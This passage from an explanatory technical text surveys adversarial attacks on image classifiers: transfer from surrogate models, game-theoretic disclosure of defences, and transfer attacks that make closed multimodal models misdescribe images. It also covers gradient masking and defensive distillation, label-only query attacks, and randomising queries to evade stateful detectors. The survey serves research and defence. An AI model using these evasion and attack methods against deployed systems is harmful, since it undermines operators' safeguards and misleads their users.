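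The figures the paper reports as "accuracy degradation" are error rates, which include the mistakes a model makes without any attack. The table below therefore also gives the no-attack error. The defended surrogate is the leaderboard model that ranked in the middle under white-box attack. VNI-FGSM is a refinement of the fast gradient sign method that takes many small steps and corrects for variation in the gradient.

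| Target | No attack | Mean of nine attacks, undefended surrogate | Mean of nine attacks, defended surrogate | VNI-FGSM, undefended surrogate | VNI-FGSM, defended surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 5.98% | 77.41% | 26.83% | 85.55% | 29.82% |
| CIFAR-10, defended | 12.28% | 14.82% | 21.28% | 15.68% | 29.47% |
| ImageNet, undefended | 24.22% | 57.43% | 32.38% | 58.16% | 34.84% |
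| ImageNet, defended | 28.34% | 30.04% | 32.56% | 30.01% | 36.41% |

Secrecy provides almost no protection for a model like an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier. Nine attacks carried over from other models raised its error rate from 6% to an average of 77%, without access to its weights or any of its outputs. That average includes one attack that barely works, while the best, LGV, reached 98.43%.

Defended targets look far safer, but this is partly due to the choice of surrogate. Attacks from undefended surrogates raised the CIFAR-10 error only from 12.28% to 14.82%. VNI-FGSM added 3.40 points to the no-attack error with an undefended surrogate, but 17.19 points with a defended one, bringing the error to 29.47%. The surrogate's defence did not have to match the target's. Earlier benchmarks had used only undefended surrogates, so they made defended models look safer against transfer than they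 are.

A defended surrogate is also usually a poor choice against an undefended target. LGV is an exception, producing a 91.89% error on undefended CIFAR-10 targets even with a defended surrogate. LGV continues to train the surrogate at a high learning rate before attacking, and Fenaux and colleagues suspect that this gradually removes the defence.

They also tested whether more robust surrogates are better at fooling defended targets. Using ten defended CIFAR-10 models from across the range of the leaderboard as surrogates, they found correlations between robustness and attack success of −0.5 to 0.5, depending on the attack. They conclude that the surrogate's robustness matters little, but a test with only ten surrogates could easily miss a moderate effect.

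### What it costs to disclose a defence

If attackers do better when their surrogate matches the target, the operator has a reason to keep quiet about having a defence. Fenaux and colleagues put a price on this with game theory. The attacker chooses a surrogate, the operator chooses a model, and neither sees the other's choice. For VNI-FGSM on ImageNet, the target's error rates are:

| | Operator deploys undefended model | Operator deploys defended model |
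|---|---|---|
| Attacker uses undefended surrogate | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Attacker uses defended surrogate | 34.84% | 36.41% |

The attacker wants a high percentage and the operator a low one, and no fixed pair of choices is stable. If the operator always deploys the defended model, the attacker uses a defended surrogate and gets 36.41%. The operator could then lower this to 34.84% by switching to the undefended model. But the attacker could respond with an undefended surrogate and get 58.16%, so the operator would return to the defended model. Both sides therefore do best by choosing at random with the right probabilities.

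Let q be the probability that the operator deploys the undefended model. An attacker with an undefended surrogate expects an error of 58.16q + 30.01(1 − q), and one with a defended surrogate expects 34.84q + 36.41(1 − q). The operator's best q makes these equal, so that the attacker gains nothing by preferring either surrogate:

30.01 + 28.15q = 36.41 − 1.57q

This gives q = 6.40/29.72, or 21.53%, and an expected error of 36.07%. The same calculation for the attacker, with p as the probability of using an undefended surrogate, is

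34.84 + 23.32p = 36.41 − 6.40p

and gives p = 5.28%. The attacker should use a defended surrogate about 95% of the time.

If the operator has to disclose the choice, the attacker picks the attack with the larger error in that model's column, which is 58.16% for the undefended model and 36.41% for the defended one. The operator therefore deploys the defended model. Disclosure raises the operator's error by 0.34 points, or 17 of the 5,000 test images.

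On CIFAR-10, the defended model is the better choice against the same attack whichever surrogate the attacker uses, at 15.68% compared with 85.55% for one surrogate and 29.47% compared with 29.82% for the other. The operator therefore has no reason to randomise its choice of model and loses nothing by disclosing it.

Disclosure helped the attacker in 11 of the 18 combinations of attack and dataset, by at most 1.04 points. The average gain in those 11 cases was 0.46 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.33 on ImageNet. When the attacker could choose the attack as well as the surrogate, the gain was 0.18 points on ImageNet and zero on CIFAR-10.

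This is a measured benefit of secrecy, and the estimate is conservative because the game assumes an attacker who knows all the error rates and reasons perfectly. Secrecy helps more against a careless attacker. One who wrongly assumes that the ImageNet target is undefended gets 30.01% instead of 36.41%, a difference of 6.4 points, and on CIFAR-10 the difference is 13.8 points. This extra benefit lasts only until attackers correct the mistake, which they can do by downloading a defended model from a public leaderboard.

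The smaller benefit, 0.34 points, remains even against a competent attacker, but only if the operator chooses at random whether to defend the model, leaving it undefended about one time in five. An operator who always deploys a defended model, as attackers would expect, gains nothing by keeping that secret.

The operator could publish those odds. With q announced as 21.53%, the attacker still achieves an error rate of 36.07% from either surrogate. Only the outcome of the draw has to stay secret, like the key in Kerckhoffs's principle, but this key is very weak because it has only two possible values. The game allows the attacker no queries. An attacker who could send a few dozen test images would probably discover which model is running, since examples from an undefended surrogate produce 58% errors on one model and 30% on the other.

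The game also counts only errors under attack. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the undefended models have an error rate 4.12 points lower than the defended ones, a difference about twelve times the effect of disclosure. Most operators will decide whether to defend a model by weighing that difference against the danger of attack, and will give little weight to disclosure.

### What it is worth to hide a defended model's weights

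Hiding a defended model's weights appears to protect it far more than hiding the fact that it has a defence. *RobustBlack* tested black-box attacks on ImageNet models, with changes limited to 4/255 per pixel. It counted an attack as successful when the model's answer changed, so mistakes the model makes without an attack do not inflate the figures.

LGV succeeded on 87.39% of images against an undefended network and on 2.17% against one defended by a 2020 version of adversarial training. The table compares three levels of access for two defended networks. AutoAttack is a standard set of white-box attacks, and Square is an attack that repeatedly queries the target.

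| Target | White-box (AutoAttack) | Queries (Square) | Best transfer from an undefended surrogate, no queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with standard adversarial training | 43.84% | 16.05% | 2.92% |
| Swin-L, the top-ranked model in the study | 25.98% | 8.65% | 1.14% |

Against a well-defended model, an attacker who cannot see the weights does much worse than one who can, and an attacker who must rely on transfer attacks because they cannot send queries does worse still. But the same transfer attacks defeat an undefended network most of the time. Secrecy can therefore add protection to a model that already has a good defence, but it is not a substitute for that defence.

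The last column makes the operator's model look safer than it is, because those attackers used undefended surrogates. With defended surrogates, the success rate of an attack called GHOST against Swin-L rose from 0.53% to 8.16%. The rate for BASES, which combines several surrogates and uses queries to weight them, rose from 1.26% to 12.55%. The average gain across attacks and defended targets was about 6.5 points. Against an undefended target, defended surrogates did 35.19 points worse on average, consistent with the pattern Fenaux and colleagues found.

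Djilani and colleagues also measured how well the gradients of target and surrogate models aligned on 1,000 images. Defended targets aligned better with defended surrogates than with undefended ones, even when the architectures were very different. This supports the explanation by Demontis and colleagues on networks far larger than those Demontis and colleagues used.

BASES reached almost half the white-box success rate against Swin-L, so at least that much of the gap in the table came from poorly chosen attacks. Better transfer attacks may close more of it. The researchers interpret the results more optimistically and recommend adversarial training as an effective baseline for models that the public uses through an API. That advice is reasonable as long as nobody treats the lowest numbers as the true risk.

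One defence, which combines a defended network with an ordinary one, ranked second on the white-box leaderboard, but several transfer attacks fooled it more often than they fooled older models with plain adversarial training. The researchers suspect that the attackers' ordinary surrogates resembled its ordinary half. Even if the owner kept such a design secret, the model would still be exposed to anyone who happened to use a common surrogate.

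### Transfer to closed image-and-text models

Commercial models that take both images and text are harder to attack because they answer in free text and their owners do not publish the architecture. Attackers usually target the vision encoder, the part that turns an image into lists of numbers for the language model. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) write in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* that many such models use a ready-made encoder like CLIP, an open model trained to match images with captions. It is usually not known whether a given closed model does so.

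The attacker starts with two photographs, say one of a beach and one of a train. They make small changes to the pixels of the beach photograph until several open encoders produce nearly the same numbers for it as for the train photograph. Then they send the altered photograph to the closed model and ask for a description. The attack works if the model describes a train.

In *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026) ran such an attack on 15 models from seven vendors, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, using 1,000 pairs of pictures. They used three versions of CLIP as surrogates and limited the change to each pixel to 16/255, four times the limit in the ImageNet tests above. They had the closed model describe the altered picture and the target picture, then had GPT-4o rate how similar the two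 descriptions were. A score above 0.5 counted as success.

Newer versions of a closed model are not always harder to attack. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports 69.20% success on Claude 4.6 and 76.50% on Claude 4.7.

These rates depend heavily on the definition of success. A similarity just above 0.5 can mean that the description includes only some elements of the target picture.

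Making a model describe an image wrongly is also easier than making it give a particular wrong description. In *SGHA-Attack* (2026), two transfer attacks made Claude 3.5 describe images wrongly in 52% and 67% of cases, but produced the description the attacker wanted in only 7% and 26%.

Attacks transfer much better to some models than to others. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) found direct transfer to commercial models less effective in its default setting, which it attributes to the larger gap between surrogate and target. For those models, it instead reports results using several surrogates and randomly varied inputs. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) found the small GPT-5 models more robust than the small GPT-4.1 models. Among open models, the same study found that one set of altered images and captions succeeded 91% of the time against LLaVA-Mistral-7B, but only 65% to 67% of the time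 against two versions of Qwen2.5-VL. *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* (2026) reports that attacks on the safeguards of language models carry over to GPT-5 much less often than to GPT-4.1, and suggests that the main reason is the separate filter that commercial platforms run on the output.

An outsider cannot easily tell why a transfer attack fails. The closed model may have a deliberate defence, or its encoder may differ from the attacker's surrogates. A difference in encoders protects the model only until someone finds a closer surrogate or a better attack. Yuan and colleagues' method raised the success rate on Claude Opus 4.6 by 12.3 points over the strongest earlier attack they tested, with the same surrogates and the same limit on pixel changes.

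## Experiments on defences that hide the gradient

Some defences use gradient masking, which is meant to stop even an attacker who has the weights. Papernot and colleagues argued that masking fails because an attacker can use other means, such as a surrogate model, to find the directions in which the model is sensitive.

### How a gradient can vanish while the boundary stays put

Suppose the owner of the 3-versus-7 classifier multiplies all 784 weights and the constant by 100. Every score becomes 100 times larger but keeps its sign, so the classifier labels every image as it did before.

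The computed gradient becomes zero. For a true 3, the gradient equals the list of weights times the probability that the classifier gives to a 7. For the image that scored −3, this probability was about 5%, so each entry of the gradient was about 0.005 in size. The image now scores −300, and the probability of a 7 is about e^−300, or 5 × 10^−131. Standard 32-bit arithmetic cannot represent a positive number much smaller than 10^−45, so the computer rounds the probability to zero, which makes the gradient zero too. With no signs to use, the fast gradient sign method leaves the image unchanged.

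The image is no safer than before. The smallest equal step per pixel that brings the score to zero is the size of the score divided by the sum of the absolute weights. That step was 3/78.4 and is now 300/7,840, both about 0.038. An attacker with the weights can divide them by 100 and get the old gradient back.

### Defensive distillation

Defensive distillation has much the same effect on a deep network, although its inventors did not intend it that way. A network with ten classes computes ten scores, called logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

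p_i = e^(z_i/T) / Σ_j e^(z_j/T)

Here z_i is the logit for class i, and T is a number called the temperature, normally 1. A higher temperature brings the probabilities closer together. *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015) proposed the following procedure:

1. The owner trains a first network with the softmax at a high temperature, for example 100.
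2. The owner labels every training image with the probabilities that this network gives.
3. The owner trains a second network of the same shape on those labels, also at temperature 100.
4. The owner sets the temperature back to 1 and puts the second network into service.

The paper argued that probabilities are better training labels than single classes because they don't make the network overconfident. It also derived a formula showing that the outputs become less sensitive to each pixel as the temperature rises. But the formula assumes that the logits stay fixed, and training at a higher temperature changes them.

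To give a confident answer at temperature 100, a network needs logits about 100 times larger than usual. Where an ordinary network has a gap of 3 between two logits, the distilled network has a gap of about 300. At temperature 1, the other class's probability is then about e^−300, which rounds to zero, and so does the gradient. Changing the temperature doesn't change which logit is largest, so the network still chooses the same class.

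Carlini and Wagner (2016) confirmed this growth in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* by measuring the logits. The logits' absolute values summed to 5.8 on average in an ordinary network and to 482 in one distilled at temperature 100.

Defensive distillation had looked very strong. In the original tests on MNIST, an attack that alters a few pixels succeeded 91% of the time at temperature 1, 24% at temperature 5 and 0.5% at temperature 100. In July 2016, Papernot and McDaniel reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that the defence also stopped the fast gradient sign method.

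Carlini and Wagner broke distillation the same month with small changes to the few-pixel attack. They divided the logits by 100 before applying the softmax, which made the gradient usable again, and simplified the rule for choosing pixels. The modified attack made the network classify 96.4% of digits as a wrong class chosen by the attacker, compared with 0.45% for the unmodified version. It changed 36 pixels on average, under 5% of the image. The same attack succeeded 86% of the time against an ordinary network and needed 45 pixels. Carlini and Wagner noted that they had tuned the attack against distilled networks, so this difference does not show that distillation made the network weaker.

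Their next paper, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016), avoided the softmax. One of its attacks subtracts the target class's logit from the largest logit among the other classes, and changes the image until the result is negative. Logits do not round to zero, so this difference always gives the attacker a gradient to follow. The paper's three attacks each measure the change to an image differently, and all three succeeded on every image tested on distilled networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10.

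Distillation made the attacker change images a little more. The average straight-line distance rose from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 distance nearly doubled, so the paper slightly undersells the defence when it calls its value almost nil. But a distance of 0.60 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image changes each value by less than 3 of the 256 brightness levels, which nobody would notice.

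A higher temperature gave no extra protection. On MNIST, across temperatures from 1 to 100, the correlation between temperature and how far an attacker had to alter an image was −0.05. The original tests had wrongly used the failure rate of one attack as a measure of the network's strength.

Dividing the logits by the temperature did not make the fast gradient sign method work against distillation, and Carlini and Wagner said they could not explain this. Rounding is therefore not the whole reason that distillation stops this attack, but an attacker can use many other methods.

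### Surrogates against defended models

Carlini and Wagner needed the distilled network's weights to defeat the defence, but Papernot, who had helped invent it, and colleagues defeated it without them. They trained three distilled MNIST networks at temperatures of 5, 10 and 100. The fast gradient sign method failed when applied directly to these networks. They then trained a surrogate on the labels each network produced and applied the method to the surrogate. The resulting examples fooled the target at every temperature. They reasoned that the surrogate learns the target's boundaries from its labels but has ordinary gradients because it has not been distilled.

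They ran the same comparison on adversarial training. The defended networks trained on examples from the fast gradient sign method, with a step of either 0.15 or 0.3 per pixel. The table gives the share of adversarial digits that fooled each network when the attacker used the network's own gradient and when the attacker used a surrogate's.

| Step in training | Step in attack | Network's own gradient | Surrogate's gradient |
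|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.3 | 10.12% | 38.54% |
| 0.15 | 0.4 | 43.29% | 71.25% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.91% | 1.31% |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 29.56% | 10.30% |

A defence hides a weakness if adversarial examples still exist within the permitted change and only the usual way of finding them fails. If no such examples remain, the defence has removed the weakness, and no attack can succeed, whatever the attacker knows.

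Training with the smaller step mostly hid the weakness. At an attack step of 0.3, attacks using a rough copy of the network produced almost four times as many successful examples as attacks using the network's own weights, although someone who has the weights should do at least as well as someone who has only a copy. The network was still vulnerable to those examples, but its own gradient did not lead to them.

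Training with the larger step looks more like removing the weakness than masking it, because the success rates of both kinds of attack stayed near 1%. Papernot and colleagues concluded that defenders should train against large changes, since robustness to tiny ones is just masking. But the protection weakened quickly beyond the training step, and the direct attack's success rate rose to 29.56% when its step was a third larger. The rates near 1% are also weak evidence of removal, because both attacks took a single step along a gradient, and the network had trained against exactly that kind of attack.

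The researchers also tried adversarial training on Google's service. The service did not support adding new adversarial examples at every training step, so they could only upload large batches occasionally. The resulting model misclassified 8.75% of ordinary digits and 100% of the adversarial ones. This is little evidence of how well adversarial training works when done properly, but an operator who depends on a hosted training service may have had no better version available.

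### How one-step adversarial training learns to mask

*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) showed why training against a single-step attack can go wrong. At each training step, the algorithm makes adversarial examples from the network's current gradient and adjusts the weights to lower the loss on them. Training can lower this loss equally well by making the network robust or by bending the loss surface close to each training image, so that the gradient there points in a poor direction for an attack and the examples are harmless.

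They studied Inception v3, an image network that Kurakin and others had trained on ImageNet in this way for an earlier paper. The attack was a variant of the fast gradient sign method that pushes an image towards the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability, changing each pixel by up to 16/256. The error rates in the table include mistakes made without any attack.

| Attack | Ordinary network | After one-step adversarial training |
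|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 22.0% |
| One step along the network's own gradient | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| One step, carried over from another network (Inception v4) | 43.8% | 36.3% |
| Random half-step, then one step along the gradient | 80.0% | 64.8% |

Examples transferred from a separate network, trained without access to the target, caused more errors in the adversarially trained target than examples made with the target's own gradient. Testing with the direct attack alone would have suggested that adversarial training had almost solved the problem. The last attack in the table moves every pixel up or down at random by half the permitted amount, which takes the image out of the bent region, and then computes the gradient. It uses only one gradient, like the direct attack, but brings back most of the errors that adversarial training had removed.

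This gradient was longer than the ordinary network's, averaging 0.17 compared with 0.10, so the defended network was if anything more sensitive close to its training images. But the gradient was a poor guide to which direction an attack should take. The cosine between the changes made by a one-step attack and by a more careful attack with many steps fell from 0.13 to 0.02, which means the two changes were nearly at right angles. An attack that started with a random step even beat one that took two steps along the gradient, so the gradient was worse than a random direction for the first step.

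Adversarial examples made from the defended network's gradient were also weak against other networks. They raised the ordinary network's error only to 36.4%, while examples from two other undefended networks raised it to 42% or more. The defended network had therefore not simply memorised the attack it trained against. Training had made its gradient a poor source of adversarial examples for any target.

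Vivek and Babu (2020), in *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training*, call the same effect "pseudo robustness". They note that training on many-step attacks avoids it but is hard to scale up, and propose extra penalties that make training on one-step attacks work better.

Tramèr and colleagues proposed a different remedy: adding adversarial examples made on other, fixed networks to the training data. The network being trained cannot weaken those examples by distorting its own gradient. For a larger network, Inception ResNet v2, this lowered the worst error under transferred attacks from 34.5% to 27.0%, while the error with no attack was about 20%. The network came first out of 70 entries in the opening round of a 2017 competition in which attackers could neither see nor query the models.

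However, an attacker who had the model's weights and used the random half-step did about as well as against the older defended network. Secrecy therefore did protect this model against attackers who could only use transfer. The paper points out that someone who can query such a model for probabilities could estimate its gradient and then use the random half-step.

### Attacks that need only the target's answers

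Estimating a gradient from probabilities is simple but slow. The attacker queries the target with one value in the image raised slightly, then again with that value lowered by the same amount. The difference between the two losses, divided by the difference between the two values, gives one entry of the gradient. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 values, so the whole gradient takes 6,144 queries. An attack with ten steps takes 61,440 queries. A single gradient for a photograph of 299 × 299 pixels takes more than half a million.

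Attackers can estimate a rougher gradient with far fewer queries by changing all the input values at once in random directions and averaging the results. Estimation can still fail on a model that hides its gradient. A distilled network returns a probability of 1 for its chosen class both before and after a tiny change, so the estimated gradient is zero.

Random search attacks a model without using a gradient. The attacker changes part of the image at random, keeps the change if the probability of the correct class falls, and otherwise undoes it. Square, the query attack in Djilani and colleagues' comparison, does this by recolouring random squares. The method still requires the model's probabilities to change when the image changes.

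The remaining attacks use only hard labels, which depend only on where the decision boundary lies. An attacker who wants a 3 that the target classifies as a 7 can start from a real 7 and move in a straight line towards the original 3. The attacker can locate the boundary to within a thousandth of the line's length using ten queries, each of which halves the interval left to search. The attacker then moves along the boundary to find points closer to the original 3.

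Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, explain that the first hard-label attacks wasted most of their queries because they chose their steps almost at random. Newer attacks get more information from each label. Suppose the attacker knows that the boundary is at a distance of 5 from the original image in some direction. They turn the direction slightly, go out the same distance, and ask for the label. If the target still gives the wrong class, the boundary is closer in the new direction. One query shows whether a turn helps, and the attacker can combine the answers for perhaps 200 random turns to estimate the best way to turn.

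On ImageNet, the version of Xu and colleagues' attack that uses no surrogate reduced the change to an image to about 12 brightness levels per value, if spread evenly, after 2,000 queries and about 2 levels after 10,000. HopSkipJump, a standard attack from 2020, was still at about 6 levels after 10,000. Forcing the model to choose a particular wrong class takes more queries, and Xu and colleagues' surrogate-free attack needed 20,000 to reduce the change to about 4 levels.

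In other hard-label attacks, the attacker searches directly for the signs of the hidden gradient and can find them from labels alone. The attacker picks a plus or minus for every pixel and finds the smallest step in that pattern that flips the answer. Then they reverse the signs in one half of the image, keep the reversal if a smaller step is now enough, and go on to quarters, eighths and so on. In the 3-versus-7 example, the step needed is 0.077 when three quarters of the signs are right and 0.038 when all of them are.

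*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that this search approaches the fast gradient sign method given enough queries. The paper also improves the search by starting from a pattern based on the image's own textures and by reversing neighbouring pixels with the same sign together. The table gives the share of 200 ImageNet images on which each attack fooled an undefended ResNet-50, with changes of up to 0.05 (about 13 brightness levels) per value. RayS is the original sign-reversing search.

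| Queries allowed per image | HopSkipJump (2020) | RayS (2020) | Liu and colleagues (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.0% | 16.5% | 55.0% |
| 100 | 15.0% | 25.0% | 66.0% |
| 1,000 | 20.5% | 89.5% | 97.5% |
| 3,000 | 23.0% | 97.5% | 100% |

Liu and colleagues also attacked four commercial image-labelling services, run by Imagga, Google, Tencent and Baidu. With the same limit of 0.05, they changed the top label on 75% to 100% of images, using about 20 queries on average. These rates may overstate the harm, because labelling services have large vocabularies with many near-synonyms, so a changed label may not be a serious mistake.

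Adversarial training helps against these attacks in a way that hiding the gradient does not, because it moves the model's decision boundary, which is all that a label-only attacker can work with. Even so, within 1,000 queries, Liu and colleagues' best attack variant fooled adversarially trained networks on 50.5% of ImageNet images and 22.5% of CIFAR-10 images, which are high failure rates for a security system.

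### Query limits and detection of similar queries

A limit on queries stops some of these attacks and barely affects others. Suppose a service allows each account 1,000 queries a day. Estimating one full gradient for a CIFAR-10 image would take a week. An attack that needs 20,000 queries to make the model assign an ImageNet photograph to a chosen wrong class would take 20 days. An attacker who wants any wrong answer from an undefended model would probably get one within a day. An attacker with more accounts could do all of these faster.

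Query limits matter more to someone who wants to alter many images. A query attack needs new queries for each image, while training a surrogate takes a fixed number, however many examples the attacker then makes with it. At a limit of 3,000 queries per image, Liu and colleagues' attack used 180 on average, so 10,000 images would take 1.8 million. An attacker on that scale would do better to train a surrogate first, or to combine the methods. Using directions from two surrogates, Xu and colleagues reduced the average change to about 5 levels after 2,000 queries, compared with about 12 without the surrogates.

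An operator can also look for the long series of nearly identical images that a query attack sends. Defences that do this are called stateful because they keep a record of past queries. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) describes how they reduce each incoming image to a short summary, compare it with the stored summaries of earlier queries, and act if the similarity passes a threshold.

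*Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) compares four designs. The oldest keeps a separate record for each account and bans accounts that send too many similar images. This works only if the operator can tell which queries come from the same person, an assumption *The Adaptive Arms Race* (2023) criticises in early detectors. Blacklight, a later design, keeps one record for all customers and refuses to answer suspicious queries.

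Blacklight works very well against attacks that take no account of it, cutting the success of some to 0%. In Liu and colleagues' tests, it detected 95% to 100% of the runs of rival attacks, but none of their own attack's runs once they had added some randomness to its queries. Other researchers have built attacks that adapt to the refusals, since an attacker can learn something about the threshold from a refusal.

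The operator cannot simply lower the threshold, because honest customers send similar images too. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) found that comparing queries one pair at a time causes false alarms and remains vulnerable to attackers who adapt. Many newer detectors look at whole sequences of queries or combine several signs. *MalProtect* (2023) uses several kinds of analysis to protect malware classifiers. With it, the evasion rate peaked at about 18%, compared with 60% or more in most cases with earlier stateful defences.

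*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) also tracks how the target's probabilities drift as an attack proceeds, which lets it use a lower similarity threshold and then filter out the extra false alarms. It reports a true positive rate of 1.00 and a false positive rate of 0.06. If those rates held on a service where one query sequence in a thousand is an attack, there would be about 60 false alarms for every attack detected, so an operator who banned accounts automatically would mostly ban legitimate customers.

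These detectors look for similar queries, so they cannot catch an attacker whose queries are not alike. An adversarial example transferred from another model reaches the service as a single image. Shi and colleagues trained their surrogate on separately generated images and sent each one to the target once, so a similarity detector would probably classify their queries as ordinary use.

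## Audits of published defences, and the signs of a masked gradient

Defensive distillation and one-step adversarial training hid weaknesses that they seemed to remove, but two cases do not show how common the problem is. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined the nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that were said to withstand an attacker with white-box access but had no mathematical proof. They left out two defences that had proofs, and ensemble adversarial training, whose paper claimed only black-box security.

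Seven of the nine defences relied on obfuscated gradients, the researchers' term for gradient masking that results from a defence's design. The researchers' attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partly, while staying within the limit on image changes set in each defence's paper.

### Three ways to spoil a gradient

A gradient is shattered when it does not exist or is wrong because the defence includes an operation with sudden jumps or loses precision in its arithmetic. Suppose the owner of the 3-versus-7 classifier rounds every brightness value to the nearest tenth before computing the score. A pixel at 0.42 becomes 0.4, and it still becomes 0.4 if an attacker raises it to 0.43. Because such tiny changes don't affect the score, the gradient is zero for almost every image.

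To compute a gradient, software first runs the image through the model to get the loss (the forward pass). It then works back from the loss to the pixels, multiplying the rates of change of all the operations along the way (the backward pass). Rounding has a rate of change of zero, so the whole product is zero. Athalye and colleagues' remedy, Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, keeps the rounding on the forward pass but replaces it on the backward pass with a smooth function that gives similar values. The simplest such function returns each value unchanged, so its rate of change is 1. The attacker then gets the plain classifier's gradient at the rounded image, with a sign for each of the 784 pixels.

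The attacker uses those signs to move each pixel by 0.05. If the brightness values are evenly spread, 392 of the 784 pixels cross to the next tenth and the rest round back to where they were. Each pixel that crosses moves by 0.1 after rounding and adds 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 to the score, for a total of 3.92. Without rounding, all 784 pixels would have moved by 0.05 and added 784 × 0.05 × 0.1, also 3.92. Either way, an image that scored −3 now scores 0.92 and the classifier labels it "7", so rounding hid the gradient without making the image any harder to attack.

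In a deep network, the stand-in's gradient is slightly wrong at every step, so the attacker usually needs more steps. The attacker also has to keep the real operation on the forward pass and use the stand-in only on the backward pass. In tests, using the stand-in on both passes made the attack many times weaker against one defence and useless against another.

Stochastic gradients come from defences that make random choices each time they run, such as resizing the image by a random amount. Suppose the random part of each computed slope is typically three times as large as the true slope. In the 3-versus-7 example, a single run gives the right sign for about 63% of pixels, and a step of 0.1 moves the score by only about 2, too little to turn a score of −3 positive. But the attacker can average the gradient over 100 runs, a technique called Expectation over Transformation. This cuts the random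 part to a tenth, which makes more than 99.9% of the signs right.

Vanishing and exploding gradients come from defences that put an image through a long chain of computations, for example by repeatedly adjusting it until it looks more like a normal image. If each of 100 computations halves the gradient on the backward pass, it shrinks by a factor of about 10^30, and if each doubles it, it grows by the same factor.

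Defense-GAN uses a generator that turns a list of numbers, z, into a picture of a digit. It replaces each incoming image with the closest picture the generator can make. An attacker can get around this with a change of variable, searching over z instead of over pixels. A perfect version of the defence would leave any picture found this way unchanged, because the generator can already make it, so the attacker can ignore the long chain of computation that finds the closest picture.

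### Results for the nine defences

The table gives each defence's accuracy under the strongest attack in the audit. Most of the CIFAR-10 tests allowed changes of up to 0.031 per value, or 8 of the 256 brightness levels.

| Defence | Images | Problem with the gradient | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | Shattered | 0% |
| Input transformations, such as compression | ImageNet | Shattered, in some cases also stochastic | 0% |
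| Local intrinsic dimensionality (a detector) | CIFAR-10 | Shattered | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10 | Stochastic | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | Stochastic | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | Vanishing | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST | Vanishing | 55% |
| Adversarial training with a many-step attack | CIFAR-10 | None found | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 (changes up to 0.015) | None found | 15% |

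The inventors of random resizing tested it against an attack on a small, fixed set of the possible resizings, which reduced accuracy to 32.8%. They dismissed an attack on a larger set as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues later averaged over the random choices in their attack and reduced accuracy to 0%.

Thermometer encoding replaces each brightness value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The original paper reported 50% accuracy for the encoding alone and 80% with adversarial training added. The audit reduced these figures to 0% and 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding scored 47%, so adding the encoding lowered accuracy. The encoding had weakened the attack used to generate the training examples, so the network never learned to resist a strong one.

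The attack on Defense-GAN was the partial success. The change of variable defeats an ideal version of the defence, but the real version searches imperfectly for the closest picture its generator can make, so it alters even pictures that the generator made. The researchers switched to a backward stand-in, which succeeded 45% of the time. They also used a stand-in to beat PixelDefend, so in practice the change of variable defeated neither of the defences with a vanishing gradient.

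The researchers could not lower the accuracy claimed for either kind of adversarial training. The protection is still only partial, since an accuracy of 47% means that an attacker with the weights can fool the classifier on more than half of all images.

### Five warning signs

From these cases, Athalye and colleagues drew up five signs that a defence may be masking its gradient:

1. One-step attacks work better than many-step attacks. A many-step attack should be the stronger of the two, so if it does worse, it has probably got stuck.
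2. Black-box attacks work better than white-box attacks. An attacker who has the weights can do everything that an attacker without them can, so the gradient must be misleading.
3. An attack with no limit on changes still fails on some images. This attacker could simply replace the image with one from another class, so any failure is a fault in the attack.
4. Random changes find adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed. If trying 100,000 random points within the limit turns one up, a useful gradient should have led to one as well.
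5. A much higher limit does not produce more successes. The higher limit permits every change that the lower one did, and many more.

The second sign appeared in the paper that introduced thermometer encoding. With adversarial training, the defence kept 80% accuracy under a white-box attack but only 67% on adversarial examples transferred from another model.

If any of these signs appears, the test has overstated the defence's strength. The absence of all five proves much less, and Athalye and colleagues warned that the list might not fit every case. Other researchers still began to treat the absence of these signs as evidence that a defence did not rely on masking. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, cited eight papers that used this reasoning and re-tested the defence from one of them.

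That defence, Parametric Noise Injection (2019), adds random noise inside an adversarially trained network and learns during training how much to add. Its inventors had reported none of the five signs. Popovic and colleagues trained networks with and without the noise on 100 ImageNet classes, with changes of up to 4/255 per value. Under a ten-step gradient attack, accuracy was 50.94% without noise and 60.60% with it. But when the attacker averaged each gradient over 25 runs, the noisy network's accuracy fell to 44.50%, which was worse than having no noise. The same reversal occurred in all 16 noisy networks they tested, across two architectures and two limits on changes.

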